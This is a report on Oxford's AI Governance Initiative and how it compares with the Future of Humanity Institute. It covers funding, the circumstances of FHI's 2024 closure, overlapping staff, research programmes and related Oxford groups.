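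Most of AIGI's recent research jobs are also short. In 2026 it advertised four two-year jobs at the Martin School. The TSG Lab's *Vacancies* lists one on AI and risk, and the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics (AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) describes another on geopolitics. The other two were on verification. AIGI's directors have other posts in the university, but its junior researchers will have to leave if the funding ends.

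The two verification researchers will continue the work of Harack's 2025 report on checking what AI data centres compute. The Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* describes their project as grant-funded but does not name the funder. In late 2024, before the Open Philanthropy grant, AIGI recruited for a two-year project on a closely related question. AIGI's *Postdoctoral Researcher* describes that project as a study of how computing hardware could reveal what kind of work it is doing while preserving privacy.

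South Korea's government supported a report on digital rights that AIGI produced with Demos, a British think tank, and published by March 2025. AIGI did not name a funder for its training programme for social scientists, though the programme pays for travel and accommodation and offers research grants. AIGI does not appear to publish a full list of its donors, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its budget comes from Open Philanthropy.

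## AI governance at Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute closed

FHI had a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy than AIGI has now, and never managed to spend a large part of it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years, some of it conditional on successful hiring. Two years later, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Researchers left, FHI could rarely replace them, and by mid-2022 it had no more staff than in 2017.

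### How FHI closed

Ough reports that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but it also faced other obstacles. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a forecasting project in the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. The university would have found the grant too hard to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

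FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI staff say the request was poorly received. They also discussed appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. Staff were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough reports no proof.

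In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The following March, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

### Why it closed

FHI attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that Bostrom also described a "pressure to conform".

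The university told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. It told The Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue work in the field. The university did not explain in either statement what was wrong with FHI's structure. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

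That reason is plausible, since FHI had outgrown the faculty, but the freeze probably made the shortage worse. Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's operations and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, while FHI still had unspent grant money.

Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, so the best evidence for the faculty's side comes from former FHI staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill.

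Some of the criticism was about Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though he had not sent it there. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

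Sandberg accepts part of the blame on FHI's behalf. He writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and failed to replace its informal early structure with a better one as it grew. These admissions make it hard to blame the faculty alone, though they do not show that closure was justified.

Press reports also brought up a 1996 email to a mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in describing how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email with an apology in January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release it. He repudiated it, but said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive.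 Critics, including the philosopher Émile Torres, took it as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Cherwell's headline used Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids".

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure, but the email may still have made FHI harder to save. The university suspended Bostrom, FHI's director, during its investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues, while refusing to discuss FHI's future with anyone but him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. By then FHI had lost months in which it might have negotiated a solution.

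### What AIGI does that FHI did

FHI sorted its key papers into eleven subjects, from existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) to ethical theory. AIGI works mainly on two of these, AI safety and AI governance. By August 2026, AIGI also listed labs for AI diplomacy and hardware among its research areas.

On those two subjects, AIGI's work is often similar to FHI's. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe published an FHI study of the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and drew lessons for other powerful technologies. AIGI's researchers on treaty verification study the same problem in more technical detail. FHI also published a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing extremely large profits. Sharing AI's benefits is a main theme of AIGI's international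 work, along with reducing AI's risks and preventing war.

AIGI has no programme on existential risk in general, whereas FHI researchers tried to estimate and compare such risks whatever their cause. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, for example, used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction, and concluded that the risks people create are probably greater. AIGI also has no counterpart to FHI's biosafety team, which studied laboratory accidents, dangerous information in biotechnology and the response to Covid-19. Biological weapons can come up in AIGI's work as a possible misuse of AI, but it does not study pandemics.

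The moral status of digital minds is also missing. This is the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that people ought to take into account. In its last years, FHI started a programme on it, led by Robert Long.

AIGI's doctoral funding is narrower too. It funds students only in engineering and computer science, while FHI's DPhil scholarships, which began in 2018, also took students from law, clinical medicine and zoology. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a further $939,263 for the scholarships in February 2020, the year the freeze began. FHI also had a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to explore. AIGI does not appear to offer anything as open-ended.

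Both FHI and AIGI have advised governments. FHI often had to persuade officials that an unfamiliar danger was real. In 2021 it helped write *Future Proof*, a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations. AIGI deals more with officials who already accept that AI needs rules and want to know what those rules should be. India's technology ministry made AIGI's November 2025 meeting in New Delhi an official event before the country's AI summit. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality*, researchers from the School have also told members of the UK parliament that the country cannot count on continued access to the most advanced AI.

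FHI lent junior researchers to government, and AIGI's affiliates have also taken government jobs. Claire Dennis, for instance, went to the UK AI Safety Institute to run strategy for the International AI Safety Report, as AIGI announced in 2024. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits AIGI with "translating research into regulation" through such people. The School is promoting its own programme, and an affiliate's job in government does not show that AIGI's research changed any regulation.

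FHI's visitors ranged from summer students to Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ether. AIGI's visiting fellows come mostly from government, political science and AI companies. They include Henry de Zoete, who advised the UK prime minister on AI until July 2024, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK's AI Security Institute.

AIGI may be as vulnerable as FHI was if one philanthropic funder changes its mind. Its Open Philanthropy grant provides roughly a quarter as much per year as the maximum in FHI's 2018 awards. The grant runs for a year longer but is tied to technical AI governance, whereas Sandberg recalls FHI's money as "generous and unrestricted". One of Sandberg's lessons from FHI is that long-term, flexible funding is more valuable than a large sum.

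### Toby Ord and Janvi Ahuja

After FHI closed, Toby Ord, who had been a senior researcher there, organized a pub gathering that former staff call the institute's "wake". By November 2024 he was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Forethought's *Toby Ord* describes him as a senior researcher at Oxford.

Ord still works on a subject he studied at FHI. According to AIGI's *Dr Toby Ord*, he studies humanity's long-term future and the risks that could destroy its potential, with a special focus on AI. The work of his that AIGI has promoted is closer to its own field. In 2025 essays on the computing power used to train AI, he argued that growth in pre-training (the first stage, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text) had slowed. Developers were turning to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but Ord thought that progress from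 this might soon level off too.

Ahuja's route from FHI to AIGI is less direct. She was an associate researcher at FHI during her DPhil, according to the Pandemic Sciences Institute's *Janvi Ahuja*. Her doctoral research was on detecting pandemics early by testing wastewater. She also held a winter fellowship at GovAI, where she studied how advanced AI could affect security, including through chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

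AIGI welcomed Ahuja as a research affiliate in November 2025. AIGI's page *Janvi Ahuja* describes her as a DPhil candidate at FHI, which had closed more than a year before she joined AIGI. By April 2026 she had finished her doctorate and was working for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its page *Janvi Ahuja*, which also mentions her AIGI affiliation. Coefficient Giving is AIGI's largest known funder, so she would have a conflict of interest if she had a say in AIGI's grants.

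Dafoe and Garfinkel also worked at FHI, and both came to AIGI through GovAI. Including Ord and Ahuja, at least four of the 61 people on AIGI's list in April 2026 had held posts at FHI. Only Ord came to AIGI more or less directly from FHI.

### Is AIGI the successor to FHI?

FHI and AIGI have had people, a host school, a major funder and a concern about advanced AI in common. But the Oxford Martin School funds research on many subjects and had stopped supporting FHI about a decade before it launched AIGI. Open Philanthropy funds so many groups in the field that its support for both is weak evidence that AIGI grew out of FHI.

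The dates also count against the idea that the School planned AIGI as a replacement for FHI. The School announced AIGI in September 2023, before the faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. People at Oxford could see that FHI was in trouble, so the School may have had its decline in mind, but there is no sign of such a plan.

AIGI is also organized differently from FHI. FHI was built around people with unusual ideas, and Sandberg says it gave little weight to plans or hierarchy. One member told him that copying FHI's structure would not recreate it, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. AIGI has defined workstreams, engineers who build technical tools, and policy staff who write for regulators. At the wake, when AIGI already existed, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organization FHI had been.

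GovAI is FHI's governance team under a new legal form, so it has a stronger claim than AIGI to be that team's successor. AIGI is better described as GovAI's replacement at Oxford than as a successor to FHI. Oxford lost its main AI governance group when GovAI left the university in 2021, and AIGI filled that gap two years later. AIGI did not take up FHI's broader inquiry into humanity's future, except in Ord's research.

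### Could the same thing happen to AIGI?

AIGI's place in the Oxford Martin School protects it from the kind of dispute that weakened FHI. The School exists to bring disciplines together, so AIGI does not need philosophers' approval to hire engineers. Its directors come from two departments, and the School could still support it if relations with one department broke down.

The faculty was able to end FHI without dismissing anyone, by letting staff contracts run out. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg counts this as a strength, because firing people at Oxford is close to impossible and short contracts let FHI take risks on unusual candidates. AIGI's junior researchers are also on short contracts, and Oxford Martin School programmes are temporary by design. So although AIGI is safer than FHI was from a hostile faculty, it is no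 safer from a funder or host that decides not to renew.

The closure of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a reason not to blame FHI's closure entirely on FHI's behaviour. GPI was founded in 2018 and used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good. Like FHI, it was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, as its job advertisement *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* shows. In November 2024 Ough cited it as a comparable group that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and called it "less zany" and easier for academics to understand. It closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. *History of GPI* gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that the faculty pushed GPI out, but it does show that getting on better with the faculty was not enough to keep an institute open.

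### Other groups at Oxford

The philosopher Edward Harcourt directs the Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the same faculty and has the permanent academic posts that FHI mostly lacked. The institute's *Institute team* lists researchers who cover privacy, law, health and social care, and children's use of AI. The institute is also the most likely place for work on some of the subjects AIGI leaves out. Theodor Nenu studies ethical questions about artificial minds, and Emma Curran works on what people owe to those who will live in the far future. David Thorstad, a former GPI philosopher who has challenged the case for putting existential risk first, was a visiting fellow in 2026.

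The Oxford AI Safety Initiative began as the safety and governance team of OxAI, a student society, and became independent in summer 2024. According to its *About Us* page, it introduces students to AI safety and supports people already working on it, with a focus on catastrophic risks. It works on a much smaller scale than AIGI. Good Ventures records two Open Philanthropy grants to it, totalling £23,575, for access to a shared office.

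The Oxford China Policy Lab's work overlaps with AIGI's work on China. AIGI announced in March 2025 that Shannon Hong, a research fellow at the lab, had become an AIGI affiliate that year. In July 2025 the two groups ran a workshop in Shanghai with the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and Tsinghua University. According to AIGI, experts from Britain, the United States and China discussed how to spot an emerging AI crisis and what their countries should do if one began.
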